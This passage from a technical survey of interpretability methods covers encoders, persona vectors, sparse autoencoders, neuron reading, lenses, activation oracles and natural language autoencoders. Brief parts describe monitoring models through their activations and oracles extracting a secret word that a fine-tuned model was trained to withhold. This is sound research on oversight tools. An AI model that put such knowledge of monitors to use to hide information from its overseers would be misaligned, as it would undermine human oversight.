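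The same algebra shows that an anchor coordinate is a direction in the encoder's opaque space, labeled with a text. Wang and colleagues concede that relatedness to a text is "less direct and explicit" than an answer to a question. In one of their examples, the title of a paper on recognizing names in text scores 0.76 with an anchor on the same task, 0.53 with an anchor about predicting the emotions of people talking to a tutoring program, and 0.38 and 0.36 with two anchors about antennas. The order is sensible, but it isn't clear what the 0.53 measures. The two titles could be close because both concern language technology, or because both propose to predict something.

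The researchers tried to make the scores more specific by using four encoders, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as judging grammar or sentiment. Each anchor then produced four coordinates with narrower meanings, but the average on three of the similarity tests fell from about 81 to 61.

### Encoders trained on descriptions

In these methods, the encoder's developers have already decided what counts as similar, usually by training on a mixture of datasets. Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023), in *Description-Based Text Similarity*, wanted an encoder specifically for the relation between a text and an abstract description of it. They require the description to describe at least some of the text's content and to be less specific than the text. For example, "The speaker regrets an earlier promise" is an abstract description of "I wish I had never told them I would come."

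Ordinary encoders handle this relation poorly because they give higher scores to texts that resemble the description itself. For "an architect designing a building", a good result would be "Frank Lloyd Wright designed Fallingwater", but an ordinary encoder might rank a general remark about what architects do for their clients higher.

To get training pairs of texts and descriptions, Ravfogel and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write five valid and five misleading descriptions for each of 165,960 Wikipedia sentences. They started from sentences because describing a given sentence is easier than finding sentences that fit a given description. For example, one sentence says that dopamine makes up about 80% of the catecholamines (a group of signalling chemicals) in the brain. A valid description is "A neurotransmitter found in the brain in high concentrations", and a misleading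 one changes "brain" to "stomach". For about 14% of the sentences, GPT-3 also rewrote valid descriptions in more abstract terms. Human raters scored how well the sentences fit 229 of the valid descriptions, giving an average of 3.69 out of 4.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of an encoder, one for sentences and one for descriptions. For a sentence vector s, a valid description p and a misleading one n, the main part of the loss is

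max(0, 1 + ‖s − p‖² − ‖s − n‖²)

If the squared distances are 0.5 to the valid description and 0.8 to the misleading one, the loss is 1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The loss reaches zero only when the squared distance to the misleading description is larger by at least 1. Since the two descriptions may differ in a single word, the encoder has to learn to separate them based on that word.

A second term, with a weight of 0.1, contrasts the valid description with texts n′ taken from other examples in the same training batch, both sentences and their descriptions:

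−log [ exp(cos(s, p)/0.1) / (exp(cos(s, p)/0.1) + Σ exp(cos(s, n′)/0.1)) ]

This term is small when the sentence is much closer to its own description than to the other texts. The misleading descriptions train the model to make fine distinctions, and the other examples train it to keep unrelated texts apart.

For the human evaluation, the researchers selected 201 descriptions that someone might plausibly search for and used them to search 9.55 million Wikipedia sentences. Crowdworkers saw the top five results from the new encoder mixed with the top five from one of four existing encoders, and marked those that fitted the description. A result counted only if at least two of three workers marked it. On average, 3.89 of the new encoder's five results counted, compared with between 1.61 and 2.2 for the existing encoders. The queries came from the same generator as the training descriptions,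 which probably helped the new encoder.

A harder test added sentences that matched a contradictory description, such as a river and a county with the same name instead of a river and a town. Among the sentences written for this test, the new encoder ranked a correct one first for 85.4% of queries, compared with 73.6% for the best existing encoder. But it also missed a relatively large number of correct sentences.

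### Directions computed from a trait description

Researchers can also compute a direction in a language model's activations from a written description. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as empathy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, notes that the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language; other language models carry out the remaining steps.

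In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the researchers applied the procedure to Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. First, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair told Llama to show the trait, and the other told it to show the opposite. Llama then answered a set of questions under every prompt, which gave 400 responses. Because a model may not follow its instructions, the researchers used ratings of how strongly each response showed the trait. They kept responses to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the negative prompts that scored below 50. Finally, they averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

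v = (mean activation, trait shown) − (mean activation, trait not shown)

If the averages were (6, 2, 5) and (6, 2, 1), the persona vector would be (0, 0, 4). The subtraction removes what the two groups share but keeps every difference between them. If empathetic responses also tend to be longer and to open with an apology, the vector will partly represent length and apologies. The ratings can confirm that the trait is present, but they can't rule out other differences.

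Later papers have varied the details of this procedure. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism, kept a question only if both the positive and the negative response passed the filter, so that both averages cover the same questions and don't differ in topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extended the procedure to 240 traits, with 2,400 positive and 2,400 negative responses for each. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the vectors still worked when a different language model, even a small open one, wrote the prompts. This suggests that their effectiveness doesn't depend on one model's phrasing, although equally effective vectors can point in different directions.

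Adding a persona vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor the model by measuring its activations along the vector. Yao and colleagues' distinction between pushing and measuring implies that a vector that works for changing a trait may not work for monitoring it.

Persona vectors require hundreds of responses for each new trait. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to turn any description into a vector in one pass. The network is a copy of the language model with some later layers removed and a small output module added. Given "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", it produces a vector that the researchers add to the original model's activations while that model answers, for example, a request to explain how to sort a list. Training adjusts only the network, not the original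 model, until the steered model produces the expected answer.

The training set contained about 16,000 descriptions taken from labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers tested 500 new descriptions on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge model gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for following the request, following the description and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 points on any of them scores 0 overall.

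| Input to the network | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| Description and request | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| Description and the model's activations on the request | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| No network, description written into the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |

The best earlier steering method, which trains a separate vector for each description, scored 0.509 and 0.630 on descriptions it was trained on. A plain difference of means, the calculation behind persona vectors, scored 0.178 and 0.322. So a network that was not trained on a description can produce a better vector for it than methods that had examples of it. Putting the description in the prompt works better than any of these vectors.

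The version that steers best is less useful for someone who wants to interpret vectors, because its output depends on the request as well as the description. "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" therefore has no single vector. The version that uses only the description gives it one, but steers much less well. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues also found that the best version's vectors for different concepts resembled one another partly because the prompts shared templates and sentence structure, so each vector partly reflects how the description is written.

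### One score, many properties

A long text has many properties, but comparing it with an anchor or a description gives only one number. *A Reflective View on Text Similarity* distinguishes three broad categories of similarity: structure, style and content. Suppose an encoder had just two coordinates, one for regret and one for informal style. An informal letter of regret would be (1, 1), a formal statement of regret (1, 0) and a chatty message about lunch (0, 1). With the letter as the anchor, the statement and the message would both score 1/√2, or about 0.71, although their cosine with each other is 0. The score therefore wouldn't show which property a text shared with the letter. Other anchors could separate the two texts, so the whole vector might still be accurate.

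Longer anchors have more properties that could produce a match. Wang and colleagues found that anchors of more than 100 tokens did clearly worse than shorter ones, and they suspect this is because longer texts have more intricate meanings and more noise.

Training on descriptions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Ravfogel and colleagues searched for "The debut novel of a french author", the results included a sentence describing *Eugénie Grandet* as a novel "first published in 1833" by Balzac, and another about a Michel Houellebecq novel that didn't mention a debut. Both sentences match "novel" and "French author", which was enough for a high score. Someone who took the query as a description of the results would wrongly conclude that both were debut novels.

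One response is to compare smaller pieces of text. The encoder in *Sub-Sentence Encoder* (2023) takes a sentence with one of its propositions marked and produces a vector for that proposition alone. Another response is to state the relevant property in an instruction, so that the same two texts can be similar when the instruction specifies topic and different when it specifies sentiment. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) gives a method for transforming the output of existing encoders to fit such an instruction. One of its tests checks whether, under a given instruction, the first of three texts is closer to the second than to the third. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) includes the same kind of test.

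However, current encoders may not follow instructions well. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) studied searches in which the query and the desired result are different kinds of text, as when a question should retrieve an answer. Models could fail to follow even simple instructions when distractors of the same kind as the query were added. An encoder that only matches texts by subject would pass an ordinary test, because the answer is usually the closest text available, but would fail once other questions on the subject were present. Myntti and colleagues suspect the cause is how developers train and evaluate these models. Fine-tuning with such distractors improved the results substantially and had little effect on other tasks.

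## Learned features described after training

Question lists and anchor texts require someone to choose the words first. With a sparse autoencoder, training finds the directions and a language model describes them afterwards.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend learning features before describing them by distinguishing between tasks that start with a concept and tasks that end with one. Finding every text that mentions dogs starts with a concept. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks is still looking for the concept, so they can't yet write the right yes/no question. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, but the researcher may not know in advance that it attracts clicks.

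### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder turns a vector into another list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the vector from that list. For an embedding e, a common sparse version computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

Training learns the matrices W and offsets b. Each number in z is the strength of one feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative score to zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, so apart from a fixed offset, the rebuilt vector ê is a sum of at most k directions. Training minimizes the squared error ‖e − ê‖². An alternative drops TopK and minimizes ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets the weight of that sum. There are usually more features than coordinates, but only a few can be active at once.

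Suppose a dictionary has three directions of length 1: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder score an embedding by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products, with no offsets and k = 1. The three embeddings from the earlier rotation example then give:

| Embedding | Scores for f₁, f₂, f₃ | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | 5 × f₃ = (3, 4) | 0 |
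| b = (4, 3) | 4, 3, 4.8 | 4.8 × f₃ = (2.88, 3.84) | 1.96 |
| c = (4, −3) | 4, −3, 0 | 4 × f₁ = (4, 0) | 9 |

The sum 3f₁ + 4f₂ would also rebuild a exactly, but it uses two features. Its penalty under the alternative loss would be 7λ, compared with 5λ for f₃ alone. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the total error.

Peng and colleagues explain why rebuilding each embedding from a few directions might make those directions meaningful. A large collection of texts covers many concepts, but a single text contains only a few. If an embedding is roughly the sum of its text's concepts, the most efficient way to rebuild many embeddings from a few directions each is to have one direction per concept. Ordinary coordinates are also hard to label because they can be rotated freely. Sparsity removes this freedom, because rotation would mix features together and the mixtures would be active in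 many more texts. A feature may still not match a concept that people have a phrase for.

### How the features get their labels

Feldhus and Kopf trace the usual labelling method to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated them most. Researchers now apply the method to learned features by giving a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and others on which it is weak or absent, then having it describe how the two groups differ.

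To label a feature, Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, show the model ten texts where the feature is strong and ten where it is weak but positive. The weak texts probably make the labels more specific, as hard negatives do for contrastive questions. One feature of news headlines was strong for a story about rescuers who found "A Big Surprise" and for one about a girl who "stunned" people, but weak for a headline daring the reader to take a more inspiring bike ride. The model labelled it "mentions being surprised or shocked". The researchers generate several labels per feature and keep the one that best helps another model tell 100 strong texts from 100 weak ones.

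### Identifying a passage from its features

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) tested with human readers whether such labels convey what is in an embedding. Park, Kim and Ko used SimLM, an encoder for document search, to embed about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. They then trained dictionaries with 32 times as many features as the embeddings had coordinates. For one passage about incomes and prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". The next strongest features, about income, fashion and culture, inflation, and salary trends, were much weaker.

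In the test, annotators saw ten passages and descriptions of the features of one of them, with each feature's strength. The other nine passages were random. Over 600 trials, the annotators chose the right passage 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Park and colleagues had reduced the weight of features that occur in many passages, because the most frequent ones tended to be abstract and hard to interpret.

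This is a good result, but random passages from such a large collection will nearly always be about something else, so "prices in the 1960s" would be enough to pick out the right one. The descriptions don't state that average income rose from $5,315 to $8,540, and the task doesn't require them to. Nine other passages about incomes in the 1960s would be a much harder test.

A second experiment asked people to predict which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher for a query, given both passages and the features of all three texts. They were right 90.3% of the time when SimLM had retrieved both passages and both were correct answers. They did slightly better, at 92.1%, when SimLM had ranked a wrong passage above a correct one. That is more impressive, because someone who ignored the features and chose the better answer would get those cases wrong. (Park and colleagues counted every passage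 except the official answer as wrong, so some of the "wrong" ones may have been good answers too.)

The dictionaries also lost information, and the most readable one lost the most:

| Average features per embedding | Variance explained | Search score (SimLM: 0.411) | Odd passage identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 48 | 0.84 | 0.338 | 82.9% |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
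| 128 | 0.89 | 0.371 | 76.4% |

The search score is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct passage, counting only the top ten results. For the last column, GPT-4.1 mini had to pick out one random passage that didn't strongly activate a feature from among nine that did. Its accuracy fell as more features were allowed per embedding, which suggests that the features became less coherent. The human tests used the dictionary with 32 features, so the described vectors lacked about a fifth of the variation among embeddings.

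### Finding out what predicts clicks

Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, uses a dictionary for discovery, as the same five researchers recommend in *Position*. It trains a sparse autoencoder on ordinary embeddings of a dataset, then uses a regression to select features that predict an outcome, such as clicks. The regression uses the same kind of penalty that pruned QA-Emb's questions. Only the selected features get labels, and each label is a hypothesis about the outcome.

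A label could fail to predict the outcome even if its feature succeeds. To bound this loss, Movva and colleagues let Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, Z whether the feature is active and Ẑ whether the text fits the label. They measure how well the feature separates outcomes as S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|, define S(Ẑ) in the same way, and prove that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

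A feature's label needs testing because a difference in outcomes found for the feature may not hold for the label. Precision is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label, and recall is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Suppose the average outcome is 0.3 higher when a feature is active, the lower of precision and recall is 0.9, and feature and label are each absent from 95% of texts. The difference between texts that fit the label and texts that don't can then fall short of 0.3 by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so it must be at least 0.19. If precision were only 0.6, the possible shortfall would be 0.42, which is more than the 0.3 difference itself, so texts that fit the label might not have a higher average outcome at all.

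On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise did better, and those that asked the reader a direct question did worse. Some findings were unsurprising, such as Democrats' criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy, but Movva and colleagues report that on two of the datasets they also found hypotheses that detailed earlier analyses had missed.

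Each of these hypotheses can be rewritten as a yes/no question and added to a question-answering embedding. This way, a dictionary can find a concept and a language model can then measure it directly.

Language-model agents can also find such concepts without dictionaries. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, in which agents propose and test hypotheses. It found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size, and its computing costs grew at a comparable rate.

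### Features as labels for documents

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes features from inside a language model instead of from finished embeddings. Llama 3.3 70B processes a document, and a dictionary trained on the model's activations computes the strength of each feature at every token. The document's coordinate for a feature is that feature's highest strength at any token. The dictionary has 65,536 features, 61,521 of them labelled, so processing a document once gives it tens of thousands of coordinates. Getting that many from yes/no questions would normally take tens of thousands of answers. Jiang and colleagues tried these embeddings on four tasks.

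One use was to describe how collections of texts differ, by comparing how often each feature occurs in them. The researchers compared the answers xAI's Grok-4 gave to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models. Grok-4 was 20 percentage points more likely to clarify an ambiguity, according to a model that judged the answers. Two baselines instead had a language model compare answers directly, then summarized or clustered the differences it reported. The baselines cost two to eight times as much and on average found smaller differences.

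Another task was to find properties that unexpectedly occur together. The researchers added ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The dictionary recovered the combinations, but a language model that was given all the texts missed some of them, depending on the order of the texts.

The same method found an unexpected pattern in the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the requests occurred together with features for "hope" in the answers, because answers to mathematics problems contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu-3 and found that it had learned the phrase and even used it in answers to some programming problems. A person would be unlikely to think of asking whether answers to mathematics problems express hope, so this example shows what discovery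 can add.

The results for clustering were more mixed. Ordinary embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money or distance, and so did an encoder instructed to group them by reasoning style. When Jiang and colleagues kept only features related to step-by-step reasoning, the solutions fell into groups by style, such as those that use "First" and "Then". These groups were less distinct than the ones from ordinary embeddings. A language model that saw only the cluster descriptions assigned 55–75% of the solutions to the right cluster, compared with 94%, 98% and 42% for the three clusters from ordinary embeddings.

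The last task was to search for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary encoder returned a text about repetitive loops, while the dictionary returned a text that kept repeating the same French words. Across six collections, the dictionary generally matched or beat the other methods, and it did best on chat data similar to its training data. Combining it with the strongest other method worked better than using either alone.

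### When the concept is already known

Sparse autoencoders do worse when someone already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues ran 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using sparse autoencoder features did no better than those using the original activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better for making a model's answers include a concept.

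Peng and colleagues note that the features only approximately reconstruct an activation, so they contain less information for detection than the activation does. They argue that these detection results don't weaken the case for using features for discovery, because a classifier can't be trained for a concept nobody has thought of. This seems right, but a feature that detects its concept poorly will also give misleading counts when used for discovery, so it matters that Movva and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues use language models to check their findings.

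These results have affected research priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into interpretable components, partly because of the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models.

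### Word-sized and description-sized features

Some learned features correspond to little more than a word. Peng and colleagues' examples include "A person named Katie or Kathryn" and "Something that ends in 'it'". Others depend on meaning more than wording. A feature for the Byzantine Empire responds to a sentence about clashes in Constantinople and to French and Spanish names for the empire. Another, learned from congressional speeches, responds to criticism of Congress for doing nothing.

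Even the larger features are topics or types of statement that recur in many texts, because a direction is only worth including in the dictionary if it helps reconstruct many embeddings. "The speaker regrets an earlier promise" could be a feature if enough texts expressed that regret. Otherwise, a reader would have to piece it together from separate features for regret, promises and the past, and a list of features doesn't show who regrets what.

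Feldhus and Kopf note that labels can also be broader than the features they describe, because language models often write generic summaries. To limit the effect of bad labels, Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 most relevant features before summarizing differences between models.

How narrow the features are depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In the numerical example, suppose that text a regrets a promise and text b regrets a purchase. Both activate f₃, so its label might be "regret". Now add a fourth direction, f₄ = (0.8, 0.6). Text b scores 5 on f₄, compared with 4.8 on f₃, and f₄ rebuilds b exactly, which cuts the error from 1.96 to 0. Only a now activates f₃, so the dictionary has one feature for regretted promises and another for regretted purchases, but none for regret in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. It reduces the error, so the loss alone gives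 no reason to stop at any particular level of detail.

One weakness that Jiang and colleagues list for their method is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on texts that a narrower feature already covers. A coordinate labelled "regret" could then be 0 for a text that expresses regret about a promise. A 0 therefore doesn't show that a text lacks regret, even if the label fits every text that does activate the feature.

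Splitting may also occur outside dictionaries. Cammarata trained an image-recognition model in different sizes. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed too confusing to interpret. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread such examples. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

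Cammarata finds that many apparently unrelated uses of a neuron in a language model developed from one another. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons can be understood this way, a sparse autoencoder is an unnecessary second model, and people who study it are studying an approximation of the language model.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the Gospel of John and the other about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Its automatic description concerns when it activates and doesn't mention John. Labels for dictionary features could also miss a shared output like this, since they usually come from the texts that activate the feature.

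A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

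The number of neurons someone would have to read also matters. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of one model's expert neurons at each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

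Even if each part of a model can be described, the model doesn't necessarily have a short description. Nobody could read 286,000 neuron descriptions for one token, however accurate, whereas Park and colleagues' annotators could work with a short list of features. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the neurons come from every layer and account for the model's whole computation, while the features describe a single finished vector.

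The neuron results weaken the case for using dictionaries inside language models, but they have much less bearing on finished text embeddings, whose coordinates aren't neurons. HypotheSAEs and Park and colleagues' search features would therefore still need a dictionary or some other way to choose directions. Jiang and colleagues' method uses Llama, which has neurons of its own, so repeating their four tasks with labelled neurons instead of dictionary features would test whether the dictionary adds anything.

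## Translating a whole vector into a paragraph and back

A sentence can express relations that a list of features can't, such as who regrets what. Some researchers therefore have a language model describe the whole vector in free-form text instead of using a fixed list of coordinates or features.

Free text has a much larger vocabulary than any dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for the concept someone needs. Like a dictionary, free text can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to notice this. A language model that describes activations might also pick up information stored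 nonlinearly, which linear probes and dictionaries can miss.

The drawback is that a language model can also reason and guess, so it may add details that the vector doesn't contain. A linear probe is less prone to this because it only computes a weighted sum. The methods for getting text out of vectors differ mainly in how much they constrain the language model.

### From single words to phrases

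The logit lens gives it no freedom at all. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by an unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results are scores for the possible next tokens. In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist applied this matrix to activations from earlier layers, which produces a ranked list of tokens for any activation. Since earlier layers may encode things differently from the last one, a newer method called J-lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix J. This matrix records how a small change at the chosen layer shifts the final activations on average:

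readout(h) = softmax(W_U N(J h))

Here N is the model's usual rescaling before the last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

But many concepts take more than one token. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ask a model to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should represent a black hole as an intermediate step. At one layer, J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but this doesn't distinguish a black hole from black coffee. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" wouldn't solve this, because "hole black" would get the same vector.

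The Concept Lens method starts with tokens from the J-lens ranking. Given the original prompt, the model completes each token into a phrase, so "black" might become "black hole". To score a phrase, the method inserts it into a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by a statement that Paris is the capital of France. The activations over this unrelated statement, minus their usual values, give a vector for the phrase, which the method compares with the original activation.

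Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts and five models. The correct concept was in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with J-lens and 54.5% with a similar lens called R-lens, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that chooses from a prepared list of concepts. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. The main difficulty is therefore proposing the right phrase. Because the model also has the original prompt when it proposes phrases, only their ranking is evidence about the activation.

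Phrases can reveal things that single tokens would miss. One model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" in the activations for that puzzle and "youngest person" in those for the other.

### Decoding text embeddings

Researchers have also tried to turn existing text embeddings back into text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced vec2text, a well-known method for doing this. Brinner and Zarrieß observe in *SemCSE-Multi* (2025) that this work has mostly been about privacy, since someone who obtains a database of embeddings might recover the documents. Recovering the exact text would show how much an embedding contains, but a reader who already has the text would learn little about what it emphasizes.

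Brinner and Zarrieß instead decode embeddings into short summaries. They work with abstracts from invasion biology, the study of species that arrive in new ecosystems. Each abstract has a separate 150-number embedding for each of several aspects, such as species or methodology. To create these embeddings, they had a language model summarize each aspect of 37,786 abstracts, then trained encoders to place summaries of the same abstract close together.

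To decode an embedding, a small network converts it into five vectors that take the place of words in a language model's input. The language model stays frozen while the small network learns to make it produce the summaries. Brinner and Zarrieß measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For summaries about species, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 5.0 with the right embedding, 13.9 with the embedding of a different abstract and 37.9 with no embedding. The comparison between the right and wrong embeddings is the important one, because a decoder that ignored the embedding and wrote plausible sentences about invasive species would do equally well with both.

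BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2VEC-GEN*, train the embeddings themselves to be decodable. They add ten special tokens to the end of a query and use the language model's activations at those tokens to make the embedding. One part of the loss pulls the embedding towards an existing encoder's embedding of the answer the model would give. The other part is

L_recon = −Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | p₁, …, p₁₀, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

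where p₁ to p₁₀ are vectors computed from the ten activations and rⱼ is token j of the answer. It is small when the frozen model can write its answer from those vectors alone. The decoded text therefore shows the likely response to a query. A question about where polar bears live decodes to a passage about the Arctic, and a request for a tutorial on fraud decodes to a refusal.

More than 81% of the embeddings decoded into a valid continuation of the query, as judged by a language model, compared with almost none without L_recon. But the average score on ten standard embedding tasks was nearly the same with L_recon (67.9) as without it (67.5). An embedding can therefore work well even if it can't be decoded, and making it decodable didn't measurably reduce performance here. The decoder reads ten separate vectors, whereas a search program compares a single vector made by processing those ten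 and averaging them, so the decoded text may include details that the averaging removed.

### Asking a model about an activation

Activations are harder to decode because nobody has a list of the correct descriptions. In Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, researchers insert an activation from one run of a model into another run and prompt the model to describe it. This takes little preparation, but the model has not been trained for the task. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override what the inserted activation contains.

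A method called LatentQA adds training on questions with known answers. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the activation comes from later in the conversation. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents such paradoxes. The researchers know the answer from the user's request, so they don't have to interpret the activation.

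*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights, and it answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training material as questions about hidden system prompts, yes/no classification questions, and prediction of the tokens before or after the activation. The explainer *Activation Oracles: simply explained* gives the rule for inserting a vector v at a placeholder whose own activation is h:

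h′ = h + (|h| / |v|) v

The rule scales v to the length of h and adds it to h, so vectors from different layers or models have a comparable size. LatentQA instead replaced h with v.

On the four main tasks, the best oracles matched or exceeded earlier methods that use a model's internals. They could also recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that didn't appear in its input. In an example on Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* page, a model trained to play Taboo gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and a user can ask the oracle for the word.

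Results are less impressive on other tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and invent details when asked for specifics. Much of their training rewards paraphrasing the words near the activation, which could explain many of their apparent successes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data that makes paraphrasing less useful, and reports modest but significant improvements.

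Questions can also lead an oracle to an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. They argue that this makes an unprompted description stronger evidence. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can answer yes because the question makes it plausible, whereas an unprompted description that mentions Russian can't have got the idea from a question.

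### A verbalizer and a reconstructor

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, without needing questions or known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that nobody can directly check whether a description matches an activation, so a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description counts as good if the result is close to the original.

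The method uses three copies of one language model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second becomes the verbalizer V, which turns an activation h into a description z, and the third becomes the reconstructor R, which turns z back into a vector. Training minimizes the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions that V writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They take activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model in their main tests.

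The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token and instructions to describe a vector in four or five short pieces of text. A language model normally looks up a vector for each input token, but here the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant that makes it much longer than an ordinary token's vector. They suspect that the extra length helps the activation pass nearly unchanged through the early layers to layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes the description one token at a time.

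The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and its output starts from its activation a at the last token. This vector can't be used directly, because it comes from reading a description and h comes from reading the original text. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* puts it, the two lie in different regions of the same space. A learned matrix A and offset b therefore move one towards the other:

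R(z) = A a + b

The reconstructor does much the same job as HyperSteer's network, but it is trained to match an activation rather than to produce a vector that causes a desired behaviour.

### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first gave both halves some ordinary training, using summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They found that training directly from exact copies of the model was unstable, because a model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a token.

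The researchers gave Claude pieces of text that ended at random points and asked for the four or five features that would be most important for a language model to predict what comes next. The last feature had to concern the end of the text. One text about Korean history broke off in the middle of the name "Joseon". Claude's summary covered the style of a historical chronicle, the sequence of events and the need to complete the name. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

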